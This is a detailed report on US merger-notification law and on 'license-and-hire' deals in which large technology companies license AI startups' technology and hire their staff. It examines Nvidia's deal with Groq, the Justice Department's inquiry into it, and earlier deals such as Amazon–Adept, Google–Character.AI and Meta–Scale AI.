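Neither March purchase required a filing on its own. But Canon, not MS Holding, stood to gain or lose from changes in the subsidiary's value. The DOJ therefore alleged that Canon had become the real owner in March, before the companies had filed notice in the United States. Canon and Toshiba settled in 2019 for $2.5 million each without admitting a violation, according to the FTC's *Canon Inc. and Toshiba Corporation Agree to Pay $5 Million* (2019).

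FTC staff later explained that they judge a company's purpose by asking whether the benefit that motivated the structure comes from avoiding or delaying a filing. Toshiba had a legitimate reason to want its money quickly, but it could get the money by 31 March only by skipping the waiting period. A company does not break the rule if it chooses a structure for an unrelated tax advantage and happens to avoid a filing as a result.

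This test could be a problem for license-and-hire deals. Joshua Wright, the former FTC commissioner, thinks most companies choose the structure because it closes quickly and with certainty. Speed that comes from a seven-page contract has nothing to do with the HSR Act, but the FTC staff's test would count skipping the waiting period to close faster as avoidance. Internal emails and board papers could show which reason mattered more.

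Proving that a company meant to avoid review would not be enough to show a violation. The FTC staff also wrote that a company does not violate the rule unless the deal's substance is something the Act covers. A buyer that deliberately stays just below the size threshold has done nothing wrong, because it has bought less than the threshold amount. In Canon's case, the substance was clearly the purchase of a company. In a license-and-hire deal, the anti-avoidance rule lets the agencies consider the hiring, the license and the payment as a whole, but it does not expand the meaning of "asset". The government would still have to show that together they amount to an acquisition of assets.

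HSF Kramer argues that license-and-hire deals have little in common with the cases the government has brought. In 1988 the government sued investors who had used an investment bank to buy and hold shares for them. One of them, Donald Trump, settled for $750,000. In 1992 the construction company Beazer paid $760,000 after using a partnership to build up a stake in a takeover target. In these cases someone else held the shares until the real buyer took them over, whereas a license-and-hire deal has no stand-in buyer and no planned second step.

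The comparison favors the companies, but it comes from only a handful of settlements. The government picked those cases because they were clear, so they are little guide to where a court would draw the line. The agencies still use the rule. In November 2025 the FTC warned the drug company Novo Nordisk about its plan to pay $6 billion, before filing, for the drug developer Metsera. By January 2026 the FTC was also examining whether some license-and-hire deals had broken the rule, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry*. The law firm advised clients to consider documenting why they had decided not to file.

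### The penalty for not filing

The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 a day. The government normally raises it each January for inflation but did not in 2026. Vought (2026) explained in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* that a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the necessary price data, so agencies would keep using the 2025 amounts.

Over 365 days, the maximum penalty is $19,377,120 for each company in violation. That is about 3% of the $650 million Microsoft paid Inflection and roughly 0.1% of the $20 billion Nvidia paid in its deal with Groq. It is less than eight times the filing fee for a $20 billion deal.

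Actual penalties can be much lower. The DOJ's complaint against Canon and Toshiba sought at least $6.36 million from each company, or $40,000 a day for 159 days. Each paid about 40% of that.

Fines on this scale are unlikely to deter a company that badly wants to complete a multibillion-dollar deal. The Act also lets a court order compliance and grant other equitable relief, which could cause more disruption than the fine. Companies may also worry about the publicity and the documents an investigation would uncover.

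### Section 7 and challenges after closing

The HSR Act determines when companies must notify the government of an acquisition, while Section 7 of the Clayton Act determines whether the acquisition is legal. Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026) explains that Section 7 bans acquiring "any part" of another company's stock or assets if the effect may be to substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. Section 7 has no minimum deal size and no deadline tied to closing, so the agencies can challenge a deal that never needed a filing. HSF Kramer notes that they often challenge deals below the HSR threshold.

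The government still has to show that there was an acquisition. Some case law favors reading that term broadly under Section 7. In *United States v. Columbia Pictures* (1960), a federal trial court in New York called "acquire" and "assets" "generic, imprecise terms" that cover many kinds of transaction. It described the test as pragmatic and said that accounting treatment was not decisive. The ruling supports looking at a license-and-hire deal as a whole, though it does not bind other courts. The FTC staff's position on non-exclusive licenses would not bind a court deciding a Section 7 case either.

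The history of Section 7 gives some support to each side. The original 1914 law covered purchases of stock but not of assets, and companies exploited the gap. Fridman describes how Congress closed it in 1950 and argues that antitrust law has repeatedly adapted to new ways around it. But this change came from Congress, whereas the Supreme Court had held in 1934 that the FTC lost its power to act once a company had bought another's stock and then completed a merger with it. A judge could conclude from this that license-and-hire deals are also a matter for Congress.

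Winning a case after the deal closes might not restore the startup. Although a court can order a company to sell shares or a factory, it cannot order engineers to return to their old employer. The court could make it easier for them to leave their new one. For example, a 2019 order involving Disney barred the defendants from interfering when the buyer of the divested business negotiated to hire certain employees. By the time a court acted, though, the startup might have lost its customers and its technology might be out of date.

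If a court decided that a license-and-hire deal was not an acquisition, Section 7 would not apply. The government would then have to use the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits monopolization and agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

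## What happened in earlier license-and-hire deals?

Other companies soon copied Microsoft's deal with Inflection. Amazon hired the founders of Adept in June 2024, and Google hired the founders of Character.AI that August. By then, Fortune (2024) was calling the method a blueprint for large technology companies. The table covers the main deals made after Inflection's and before Nvidia's with Groq.

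| Deal | Reported payment | License | Staff hired | Stake taken | Earlier valuation | Remaining company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon–Adept, June 2024 | Undisclosed, but enough for investors to roughly recover $414 million | Non-exclusive | About two-thirds | None | $1 billion | Continued under a new chief executive |
| Google–Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Non-exclusive | Both founders and about 30 others | None reported | $1 billion | Announced bankruptcy in October 2026 |
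| Amazon–Covariant, August 2024 | $380 million | Non-exclusive | About a quarter | None reported | $625 million | Continued under its former operating chief |
| Meta–Scale AI, June 2025 | More than $14 billion | None reported | Chief executive and some senior engineers | 49% | $13.8 billion | Cut 200 jobs and lost major customers |
| Google–Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Non-exclusive | Chief executive, a co-founder and research staff | None reported | $3 billion (OpenAI's planned purchase) | Cognition bought it the same month |
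| Nvidia–Enfabrica, September 2025 | More than $900 million | Yes, exclusivity unclear | Chief executive and others | None reported, but Nvidia was already an investor | Unclear | Unclear |

The companies confirmed few of these payments. Amazon declined to disclose the terms of its license from Adept (ThePrint, 2024) and did not publish the price of its Covariant license. Most figures come from journalists' unnamed sources and may not all cover the same payments. Fridman gives $2.4 billion as the price of Google's license from Windsurf. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), three senators who urged the FTC and the DOJ to scrutinize these deals, give it as the value of the whole deal. If the senators are right, part of the money may have gone to the people Google hired.

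### Adept

Former OpenAI and Google researchers founded Adept in 2022 to build agents that automate office work, such as extracting information from documents and processing applications. It raised $350 million in March 2023 at a reported valuation of $1 billion, according to GeekWire. But training large models was expensive, and Adept said in a blog post about the deal that its original plan would have required devoting much of its attention to fundraising.

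That explanation qualifies Fridman's claim that the large companies all chose successful startups rather than ones desperate for a way out. Adept was not desperate, and it had reportedly also discussed deals with Meta and Microsoft, but its founders evidently doubted that they could keep funding their research on their own.

Albergotti (2024), in *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back*, reported that Adept would receive about $25 million and that its investors would roughly recover the $414 million they had put in. Amazon did not pay the investors directly. The founders arranged the repayment out of Amazon's money, and some of Albergotti's sources said that David Luan, the departing chief executive, oversaw the process. The two sums total about $439 million, but Amazon may have paid less if Adept used some of its own cash.

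Albergotti suggests that Amazon wanted only Adept's people, not its models or business customers. Amazon had likewise said that the deal was not an acquisition because it had no interest in owning Adept's business and technology. But Amazon executive Rohit Prasad told staff in an internal memo that the company was licensing Adept's agent technology, a family of models and a few datasets, and that the license would speed up its own work on agents. Amazon could want to use the technology without wanting to own it. The size of the payment supports Albergotti's view better than the memo does, because it seems to match what investors had put in rather than any estimate of what the technology was worth.

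Accounts conflict on how many employees moved to Amazon. Fridman says nearly two-thirds of the staff did, consistent with Albergotti's statement that about a third remained. But two months after the deal, GeekWire wrote that about a third had joined Amazon, probably confusing those who left with those who stayed. Amazon said about 20 employees would remain. If they were a third of the company, roughly 40 moved.

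Adept's head of engineering, Zach Brock, became chief executive, and the company dropped its more ambitious research to focus on products for businesses.

Amazon built a San Francisco research lab around the people it had hired from Adept. The lab produced Nova Act, a model that carries out tasks in a web browser. One Adept co-founder left after four months and two others after about a year. When Luan resigned in February 2026, four of the five co-founders Amazon had hired were gone, according to GeekWire. In July 2026 Amazon said it was closing the site, although Nova Act remained on sale. GeekWire reported that more than a dozen of the people from Adept had left by then.

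In any talent deal, including an ordinary purchase, the hiring company risks losing the people it hired. That loss is worse in a license-and-hire deal because the company doesn't own the startup's business or technology, so it has less left if the people leave. Two of Adept's co-founders went on to work for Meta and a third for the data company Databricks.

### Covariant

Amazon's next deal was with Covariant, which makes AI systems for warehouse robots. Three of its four founders and about a quarter of its staff of more than 160 agreed to join Amazon. That is roughly 40 people, about as many as Amazon had taken from Adept. But Covariant kept about 120 employees and a business with large customers, including the medical supplier McKesson and the German retailer Otto Group. Ted Stinson, its chief operating officer, became chief executive, and the fourth founder, Tianhao Zhang, stayed to run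 the company with him.

Amazon seems to have considered buying Covariant. According to GeekWire, Bloomberg reported Amazon's "takeover interest" in July 2024, a month before the deal. This does not show why Amazon chose a license instead. It may have worried about merger review, or decided it did not need a company that sold robotics software to other retailers.

The $380 million price came out only later. Fridman's source for it is a January 2025 Washington Post article about a whistleblower who complained about the deal. According to the headline, the whistleblower described Covariant as a "zombie" startup, meaning one that still exists legally but has little future. This is one person's allegation, and a complainant has a reason to describe the damage in strong terms. But an insider may know about contract restrictions or departing customers that the public announcement would not mention.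 Covariant's staff numbers at the time of the deal don't settle whether the description is accurate, because a company can keep most of its employees and still lose the few who could improve its product.

Covariant's investors probably did better than Adept's, assuming that most of the reported payment reached them. The payment was about 1.7 times the $222 million the company had raised, but only about 60% of its 2023 valuation.

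The hiring also turned out better for Amazon. Pieter Abbeel, a Covariant co-founder, joined to work on warehouse robots. By July 2026 he was leading Amazon's research on its most advanced AI models. That research continued after the lab built around Adept's staff closed.

### Character.AI

Character.AI ran a service where people talked to chatbots with invented personalities. Google hired the company's two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and about thirty others. It paid far more and hired fewer people than Amazon had in either of its deals. Google paid roughly $90 million per person, although most of the value was probably in Shazeer. The Wall Street Journal's headline described the deal as a payment to bring back "an AI genius" who had quit Google.

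Most of the staff stayed. The company's general counsel, Dominic Perella, became interim chief executive. Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025) describes how, a few days later, he faced questions about the company's future from about 100 employees at a staff retreat in Napa, California. If nearly all the remaining employees attended, Google had hired around a quarter of the workforce.

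Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, a little over two years after its deal with Google. The loss of its founders may not explain the bankruptcy, because the company had also faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. The best known concerned a Florida boy who died in February 2024, six months before the deal. The founders were still running the company then, so their departure cannot have caused the events behind that case.

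The deal may still have contributed to the bankruptcy. If the company had kept its founders and more of its researchers, it might have raised money more easily or made its product safer. It might equally have faced the same lawsuits and failed sooner without Google's payment. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence of how license-and-hire deals affect startups.

The Character.AI deal is better evidence about who ends up with the legal risk. Character.AI kept the chatbot service and stayed responsible for it, as one would expect when the buyer takes a license rather than the company. But some of the families sued Google too. In early December 2026 Character.AI announced that a bidder had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, little more than 1% of what Google had paid for a license and thirty-odd people. The sale still needed court approval.

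### Windsurf

Windsurf was for sale before Google became involved, and OpenAI had tried to buy it in a deal that valued it at $3 billion. After that failed, Google hired the chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and the research and development team, and took a non-exclusive license to the technology. Google reportedly paid $2.4 billion, 80% of OpenAI's price, although the existing owners kept the company, its customers and most of its employees.

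OpenAI was apparently willing to pay only a quarter more for all of Windsurf than Google paid for the license and the core team. This supports the view that AI companies see most of a startup's value in its leading staff and technology. The comparison is rough, because the two buyers may have valued Windsurf differently and Google's figure may include pay for the staff it hired.

Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, could buy what remained of Windsurf partly because Google's license was non-exclusive and Windsurf had kept its technology. Cognition presumably wanted the product, the customers and the staff who sold and supported it. Of the deals in the table, this is the clearest case of a company that was still worth buying after its leaders had left, which fits poorly with Fridman's description of the startups as legally independent but "competitively hollowed out".

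The outcome also depended on luck, because a competitor had to want the business and be able to act within days, before customers and employees left. Windsurf had a working product in one of the busiest parts of the AI market, while a startup that mainly did research would have had less to sell.

### Scale AI

Meta's deal with Scale AI belongs with the others because Meta hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to run its new AI lab and also hired some of Scale's senior technical staff. But Meta took a large stake in Scale, and no license was reported. Meta had no obvious need for a license because it could buy Scale's training data as a customer.

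Meta bought shares, so the argument that a non-exclusive license is not an asset is irrelevant to this deal. The HSR Act covers voting securities, and press reports at the time described Meta's shares as non-voting. That would explain why so large a purchase did not need a filing.

Meta also paid generously. Its $14 billion for 49% of the company implies a total value of about $29 billion, roughly twice the $13.8 billion at which investors had valued it in 2024. Accel, an early investor, expected to receive $2.5 billion, according to a Bloomberg report that Fridman cites. She contrasts this with Adept, whose backers only got their money back.

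Scale's business then suffered. Within weeks the company cut 200 full-time employees, about 14% of its workforce, and stopped working with 500 contractors. Google, its largest customer, and many others cut ties because they regarded Scale as effectively part of a competitor. By December 2025 Scale was cutting pay, and one investor compared it to a "gutted fish". Warren and colleagues collected these facts to argue for tougher enforcement, so they had no reason to look for signs of recovery. But they took the job cuts and lost customers from news reports by CNBC, Reuters and Business Insider.

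Meta's stake probably did more immediate damage to the startup than its hiring of Wang. The customers said they were concerned about Meta's ownership, because AI companies reveal something about the models they are building when they send work to a data supplier. Wang's departure alone would probably not have driven Google away.

### Enfabrica

Enfabrica designs networking chips that connect large numbers of AI processors. CNBC reported in September 2025 that Nvidia had paid more than $900 million in cash and shares to hire Enfabrica's chief executive, Rochan Sankar, and other employees and to license the company's technology. Much less is public about this deal than about the others. The missing details include how many people moved and whether the license was exclusive.

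Nvidia had been an investor in Enfabrica since 2023, but it still chose a license over a purchase. Three months later, it made the much larger deal with Groq.

Nvidia still buys companies outright, however. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, as Constantin notes. Its record gives little reason to assume that it would prefer either an acquisition or a license-and-hire deal for Reflection.

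### How Reflection compares

Reflection and Adept both set out to build advanced models whose computing costs far exceeded the companies' revenue, and both needed either a great deal of new capital or a richer partner. Reflection has raised about eleven times as much as Adept had, but it has also committed to spending much more.

The prices of earlier deals are little help in estimating what Nvidia might pay. Microsoft paid about 16% of Inflection's last valuation, while Google paid 270% of Character.AI's. At the $25 billion valuation Reflection was seeking, those percentages imply a price between $4 billion and $67.5 billion. At its October 2025 valuation of $8 billion, the range is about $1.3 billion to $21.6 billion, which is still too wide to be useful.

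The percentages vary so much partly because a startup's valuation reflects what investors expected at its last funding round, which can be badly out of date by the time of a deal. Inflection had disappointed its investors since its last round. Character.AI's valuation dated from 2023, and Google particularly wanted one of its founders. Reflection's position is hard to judge because it released its main product in the same month the talks became public.

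Nvidia's existing shareholding in Reflection has a precedent. Microsoft had invested in Inflection before hiring its staff in the first of these large AI deals. Nvidia had also invested in Inflection, so it was a shareholder in the startup whose staff Microsoft hired. A shareholder knows more about a startup than an outsider does. How much of a license fee Nvidia would get back depends on what percentage of Reflection it owns, which can't be worked out from the $800 million it reportedly invested.

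If Nvidia combined a larger stake with hiring, the closest precedent would be Meta's deal with Scale AI. Scale lost customers after that deal. Reflection might be less exposed to such losses because it is aiming at banks, governments and other institutions that do not make AI chips or models, whereas Scale sold to Meta's direct competitors. Some of these institutions might welcome Nvidia's backing. Companies that make competing chips, or cloud providers that design their own, would have more reason to hesitate before building on a model that Nvidia partly controlled.

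A bigger difference is that Reflection's main product, Beam, is a model that anyone, including Nvidia, can download for free. None of the earlier startups had a main product like that. Google and Amazon paid for the right to use technology that the public could not simply copy.

Beam's license would also affect what was left of Reflection. Windsurf's remaining business attracted a buyer because it had a product with paying customers. Reflection could keep offering Beam and helping institutions install it, but any competitor could do the same with the published weights. The engineers best able to develop a successor might also be at Nvidia. Reflection would still have its government agreements and relationship with the Shinsegae Group, but these would be worth more if customers need continuing support than if they only want to download a model.

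No report gives the number or names of the people Nvidia might hire, so the most important comparison with earlier deals isn't possible yet. If Nvidia hired nearly everyone, as Microsoft did with Inflection, Reflection would have to find a new business with almost no staff. If it hired a quarter, as Amazon did with Covariant, Reflection would still have about 170 employees, but its prospects would depend on whether Laskin, Antonoglou and the people who trained Beam left.

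## Why is the Justice Department investigating Nvidia's deal with Groq?

The Justice Department reportedly wants to know whether Nvidia designed its deal with the chip startup Groq to avoid merger review. The deal is the closest precedent for Reflection because Nvidia itself licensed Groq's technology and hired its leaders without buying the company.

### The deal

Groq, a California company, designed chips for inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer users' requests. Its language processing unit (LPU) holds data in fast memory on the chip itself, which shortens the wait for an answer. Nvidia's general-purpose processors dominate model training but face more competition in inference.

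On 24 December 2025, Groq announced that Nvidia had taken a non-exclusive license to its inference technology. It said founder Jonathan Ross, president Sunny Madra and other employees would join Nvidia to develop the technology further. Simon Edwards became Groq's chief executive, and its cloud service, GroqCloud, would keep operating.

The Miami Herald article *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal queried by Warren, Blumenthal* reported that most of Groq's software engineers and hardware designers moved to Nvidia, and that Groq did not file the agreement for antitrust review. The business site SightsIn Plus reported that roughly 90% of all Groq staff would move.

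The payouts resembled those in an ordinary acquisition. Axios' *Nvidia deal a big win for Groq employees and investors* (2025) reported that shareholders would receive large sums even though no shares changed hands. Employees who moved to Nvidia got cash for their vested shares and Nvidia stock for their unvested ones, according to The Decoder, and people who had worked at Groq for less than a year did not lose out, as many at Windsurf nearly did. When Nvidia has bought whole companies, it has similarly converted their employees' stock awards into its own.

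### What Nvidia paid

News reports in December 2025 put the price at about $20 billion. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) gives a lower total of $17 billion: $13 billion at closing and $4 billion, including interest, due within a year. Its quarterly filings for the periods ending in April and July 2026 show the debt shrinking on schedule.

| Date | Paid so far | Still owed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | $13.0 billion | $3.92 billion |
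| 26 April 2026 | $13.0 billion | $3.96 billion |
| 26 July 2026 | About $15.9 billion | $0.99 billion |

The missing $3 billion is probably pay for the people Nvidia hired. If employees must stay to earn their new stock, a company normally records the stock as a pay expense over later years and leaves it out of the purchase price. The Information wrote at the time that the $20 billion might also include future payments tied to the hires' performance. Nvidia's filings do not itemize either amount, so this explanation is a guess.

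Nvidia's $17 billion figure includes the later installments, so it is not just the upfront portion of the $20 billion. The Decoder reported that Groq's shareholders would receive about 85% of their money up front, and 85% of $20 billion happens to be $17 billion.

Nvidia recorded only $2.5 billion for Groq's existing technology, based on an estimate of what it would cost to recreate. It recorded the other $14.4 billion, about 85% of the recorded price, as goodwill, which is the part of a price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets a buyer gets. Nvidia attributed the goodwill mainly to the workforce and the future development of the licensed technology.

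Under American accounting rules, a company records goodwill when it acquires a business, but not when it only buys a license. Nvidia's balance sheet has a separate category for patents and licensed technology, but the assets in it had cost only $528 million in total as of January 2026. The $2.5 billion of Groq technology must therefore be listed among Nvidia's "acquisition-related" assets, which means Nvidia accounted for the deal much like a takeover.

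The annual report also says the goodwill is tax deductible. At the federal rate of 21%, deducting $14.4 billion would eventually save Nvidia about $3 billion. A company that buys another's shares generally can't deduct goodwill, so Nvidia had a sizable tax incentive not to buy Groq's shares.

### Groq since the deal

Groq has survived as a cloud company but has apparently stopped competing with Nvidia in chips. CFi.CN's *Groq获3.5亿美元融资转型AI云服务 估值35亿* (2026) reported in August that Groq had moved from developing its own chips to running mainly Nvidia's, and had become an important Nvidia customer. SiliconANGLE's headlines called Groq an "inference chip startup" in June, in Deutscher's (2026) *Inference chip startup Groq raises $650M to grow its cloud platform*, and an "AI cloud operator" in her August article.

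The change may be less complete than CFi.CN suggests. In June, CBINEWS's *推理芯片初创公司Groq融资6.5亿美元，加速云平台扩张* (2026) still described Groq's cloud as running on LPUs. The August description may refer mostly to the capacity Groq is adding, while its older data centers still use its own chips.

On 16 March 2026, less than three months after the deal, Nvidia announced an inference processor based on Groq's technology. Designing a chip usually takes much longer, so Groq's engineers had presumably done much of the work before they joined Nvidia. According to CBINEWS, Groq plans to get some of its new computing capacity from Nvidia's LPX systems, which contain this processor, so it would depend on Nvidia for machines built on technology that Groq invented.

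Groq's cloud business seems to be growing. The company reported 5 million developers on its service in June and more than 6 million users in August, although the later count also includes companies. It operates 13 data centers and plans to expand its power capacity from 54 megawatts to more than 200 by 2027.

Groq also raised $650 million from investors in June to rebuild as an inference cloud, as Dina (2026) reported in *Groq's $650M raise rebuilds it after Nvidia*. It raised another $350 million in August at a valuation of $3.5 billion, down from $6.9 billion before the Nvidia deal, according to Dina (2026) in *Groq closes $350M Series A at $3.5bn evaluation*. A Series A is usually a young company's first large funding round, so the August round's name fits a business that is starting over.

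Groq said the lower figure reflected its new position after the license and its founder's departure, not a fall in value. That is partly fair, since the company no longer has the same business. Groq is clearly more than an empty shell, because the August valuation, without the $1 billion of new money, still leaves about $2.5 billion for everything else, a little over a third of the earlier figure.

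Nvidia planned to invest in the August round, according to PYMNTS's *Groq Raises $350 Million to Fund AI Inference Goals* (2026). If it did, Nvidia is now Groq's licensee, supplier and shareholder. Groq still competes with other cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, but that does not replace the competition it once gave Nvidia.

Groq also lost a potential customer, OpenAI, which had reportedly considered using its chips for some inference work. The talks ended after the Nvidia deal, and OpenAI later agreed to buy three gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia. OpenAI might have done so anyway, because it already depended heavily on Nvidia's chips.

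Other startups, including d-Matrix, still design inference chips. Fortune (2025) quoted the analyst Karl Freund, who expected the deal to raise d-Matrix's valuation. A high price for Groq could encourage investors to fund another challenger to Nvidia, even if they hope Nvidia will eventually pay for that one too.

### The senators' letter

On 19 March 2026, two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Warren and Blumenthal (2026) argued that Nvidia had "effectively acquired Groq in all but name". They asked Huang to answer several questions by 3 April:

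- Why did Nvidia license the technology and hire the staff instead of buying the company, and was it trying to avoid antitrust scrutiny?
- What were the terms, and which employees and technologies did they cover?
- What percentage of Groq's workforce had Nvidia hired or would it hire?
- Who would own the LPU technology, and would Groq keep licensing it to other companies?

Nvidia replied publicly that it "did not acquire Groq, which continues to be a separate and independent business". A spokesperson told Bloomberg that Nvidia had bought a non-exclusive license and hired engineers. This describes the deal's structure but doesn't explain why Nvidia chose it. Nvidia is not known to have publicly answered the senators' individual questions. The last question is especially important because it bears on whether the license is non-exclusive in practice.

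The letter overstates its case in places. It repeats a CNBC report that Nvidia would get "all of Groq's assets", but Nvidia's annual report, published around the same time, says the company bought no customer contracts, existing products or shares. Groq also kept its cloud business. The senators replaced references to the HSR Act with "antitrust law" when they quoted the FTC's anti-avoidance rule, which makes the rule look broader than it is, because it concerns only the duty to notify the government. A press release from Warren's office says OpenAI bought more from Nvidia "as a result" of its talks with Groq ending, while the letter says only that one event followed the other.

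### The investigation

The New York Times reported the Justice Department's investigation on 9 September 2026, citing two people familiar with it (summarized in Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports*, 2026). The department opened the investigation soon after the companies announced the deal in December, so the senators' March letter did not prompt it. The department has since sent Nvidia a formal request for information. It could seek a fine if it finds wrongdoing, but it is unlikely to try to unwind the deal.

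Nvidia called the Groq story "a prime example of the American system working as designed". Groq and the department did not immediately respond to Reuters. Nvidia's filing for the quarter ending in April 2026 mentions government inquiries in general terms but does not name this one. The omission means little, since any fine would probably be too small to matter to Nvidia's shareholders.

If the Times's sources are right about the likely remedies, the possible fine suggests that the department is looking mainly at whether Nvidia should have filed notice of the deal, and less at whether the deal harmed competition. Fines are the penalty for failing to notify the government, whereas a government win under Section 7 usually leads to an order to block or undo the deal.

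A fine at the maximum daily rate, counted from the announcement to 5 December 2026, would be about $18 million. Nvidia earned that much about every 40 minutes in the quarter to July.

### What the government would have to show

In a filing case, the government would have to show that Nvidia in substance acquired assets. If it relied on the anti-avoidance rule, it would also have to show that Nvidia chose the deal's structure to avoid filing. It would not need to prove harm to competition.

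Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, expects the department to have difficulty because antitrust law generally looks at whether control of a company has changed hands, and a non-exclusive license doesn't transfer control. That test is slightly too strict, because the HSR Act also covers asset purchases, and a buyer can acquire assets without controlling the seller.

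The government would have good evidence that Nvidia bought more than a license. Most of Groq's engineers moved, Groq largely gave up designing chips, and Nvidia recorded goodwill as it would for an acquired business. The government could also cite a marketing document from Nvidia's March conference, in which Nvidia says that Groq extends its systems much as Mellanox did. Nvidia bought Mellanox, a networking company, outright. But the comparison is about technology, so a judge might give it little weight.

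#### The license is non-exclusive

Nvidia's strongest defense is probably that it could reasonably have relied on the FTC staff's long-standing position on non-exclusive licenses. Groq still owns the LPU technology and may license it to anyone.

The government could reply that the license is exclusive in practice because the chip's designers now work for Nvidia. The bank analyst Stacy Rasgon made a similar point on the day of the announcement, writing in a note that the structure "may keep the fiction of competition alive" (quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement*, 2025). The government's argument would be much weaker if Groq had licensed the LPU to someone else since the deal, but no such license is publicly known.

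#### Groq survives

Groq has customers, new investors and a valuation in the billions, so it did not dissolve after granting the license. Even HSF Kramer thinks a license could count as exclusive if the company that grants it then dissolves.

Groq's survival is less helpful to Nvidia if the question is what happened to the chip business. Buying one division of a company is still an acquisition, even if the company keeps another. The government could say that Nvidia took Groq's chip business and left the cloud business. Nvidia would answer that Groq kept its patents and products and chose its new strategy itself. But both companies knew when they signed that most of the hardware designers were leaving, so they could have predicted the result.

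#### Workers may change jobs

California generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, so Nvidia could have hired any of Groq's engineers individually without telling the government.

Nvidia's accounts help its case because, if most of the $17 billion was for the workforce and future development, most of it was for things Groq could not legally sell as assets. The government could answer with Fridman's point that payments this large to the startup itself are not ordinary license fees.

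#### Nvidia's purpose

Establishing Nvidia's purpose depends largely on internal documents, which the government may obtain through its request. Nvidia could offer two believable reasons for not buying the whole company. One is the tax deduction, and the other is that it did not want Groq's cloud business, which competes with Nvidia's own customers.

They do not explain why Nvidia took a license instead of buying the chip business's assets. An asset purchase would have brought a similar tax deduction and excluded the cloud business, but it would have required a filing. The obvious remaining advantage of a license is speed, since a long review could have delayed the processor that Nvidia announced in March. FTC staff treat skipping the waiting period as a form of avoidance. Nvidia may have had another reason, such as leaving Groq free to keep using its own chips, but it has not given one publicly.

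Nvidia's statement about the American system would be more useful in a Section 7 case, where a court would consider the deal's effects. Nvidia could argue that it brought Groq's technology to far more customers than Groq could have reached alone. The government would stress Nvidia's share of the market for high-end data center processors, which the senators put at roughly 90%, and argue that Nvidia removed a challenger in the part of the business where it was most vulnerable.

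### What the case could mean for Reflection

As of 5 December 2026, there was no known lawsuit or settlement over the Groq deal, and the most recent detailed account of the investigation was from September. The open investigation shows that officials consider the question worth examining, but it sets no rule and does not change Nvidia's duty to file for a Reflection deal.

How much the investigation helps Nvidia plan depends on how it ends. If the department closed the case without comment, companies would be encouraged, but they would not know whether officials had accepted the deal's structure or merely lacked evidence. A settlement would bind only the parties, but the complaint filed with it would show which facts the department considers decisive, such as the share of engineers hired or the size of the payment. A court ruling would carry the most weight, but it would probably come long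 after Nvidia and Reflection had made their decision.

A ruling on whether Nvidia should have notified regulators of the Groq deal would apply fairly directly to Reflection, because that question doesn't depend on what the startup makes. Findings about competition would apply much less well, because Groq designed chips that competed with Nvidia's main product, while Reflection makes AI models and rents Nvidia's chips to train them.

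The investigation could affect a Reflection deal even without an outcome. Nvidia would be making another license-and-hire deal while the government was asking why it had made one with Groq, and its lawyers would have to assume that officials might read whatever its executives wrote about the choice. A month after the investigation became public, the Financial Times reported that such a deal was one of the possibilities for Reflection, so the investigation has apparently not ruled it out.

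## What else have US regulators done about these deals?

The Groq investigation follows at least three federal inquiries into license-and-hire deals. None of the three has led to a known lawsuit, fine or settlement. In 2026 the agencies began considering whether to change the filing rules, but as of 5 December there was no known proposal aimed at these deals.

### The earlier inquiries

The FTC's inquiry into Microsoft and Inflection became public in June 2024, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the agency had subpoenaed both companies. The FTC wanted to know how and why they had negotiated the deal, and whether Microsoft had structured it to avoid merger review. Microsoft said it was confident that it had met its reporting obligations. The FTC has not announced a result.

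A month later, Reuters reported that the FTC had asked Amazon for more details about its deal with Adept. Informal requests like this need not lead to a full investigation, and there is no sign that this one did.

The third inquiry came from the DOJ. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the department was in the early stages of examining whether Google had structured its agreement with Character.AI to avoid a formal merger review. Google responded that Character.AI remained a separate company in which it had no ownership stake. Nvidia later defended the Groq deal in much the same way.

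The agencies often drop investigations without announcing it, so their silence could mean that they found no violation, lost interest or are still investigating. The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, which leaves time to act on all three deals. In May 2026, five attorneys general, led by the California Attorney General (2026), wrote that whether such structures break the anti-avoidance rule still appeared unresolved.

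The first two inquiries began under President Biden and the third under President Trump, so both administrations had doubts about the structure. Neither is known to have challenged it in court.

### Ferguson and Meador

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's Republican chairman, told Bloomberg Television on 16 January 2026 that the agency was starting to examine these deals to make sure companies were not using them to get around merger review, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). WilmerHale reported that he ruled out a "one-size-fits-all rule" but said the FTC might issue guidance in the coming months. The law firm Proskauer took his comments as a sign that the FTC would judge the deals case by case, as it now does with noncompete agreements, which stop workers from joining competitors.

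Ferguson also blamed the Biden administration, saying companies had tried to escape review because it "was trying to block all deals". The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, cites a 2025 research paper that gives this claim some support. The paper found that startup acquisitions rose from 2% of the agencies' merger challenges in 2011 to 2019 (five deals) to 15.2% in 2020 to 2023 (14 deals).

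Those percentages imply about 250 challenges in the first nine years and about 92 in the next four, so the overall number per year actually fell. The agencies had become much more willing to challenge purchases of startups, which is a narrower claim than Ferguson's. (The later period also includes 2020, when Trump was president.)

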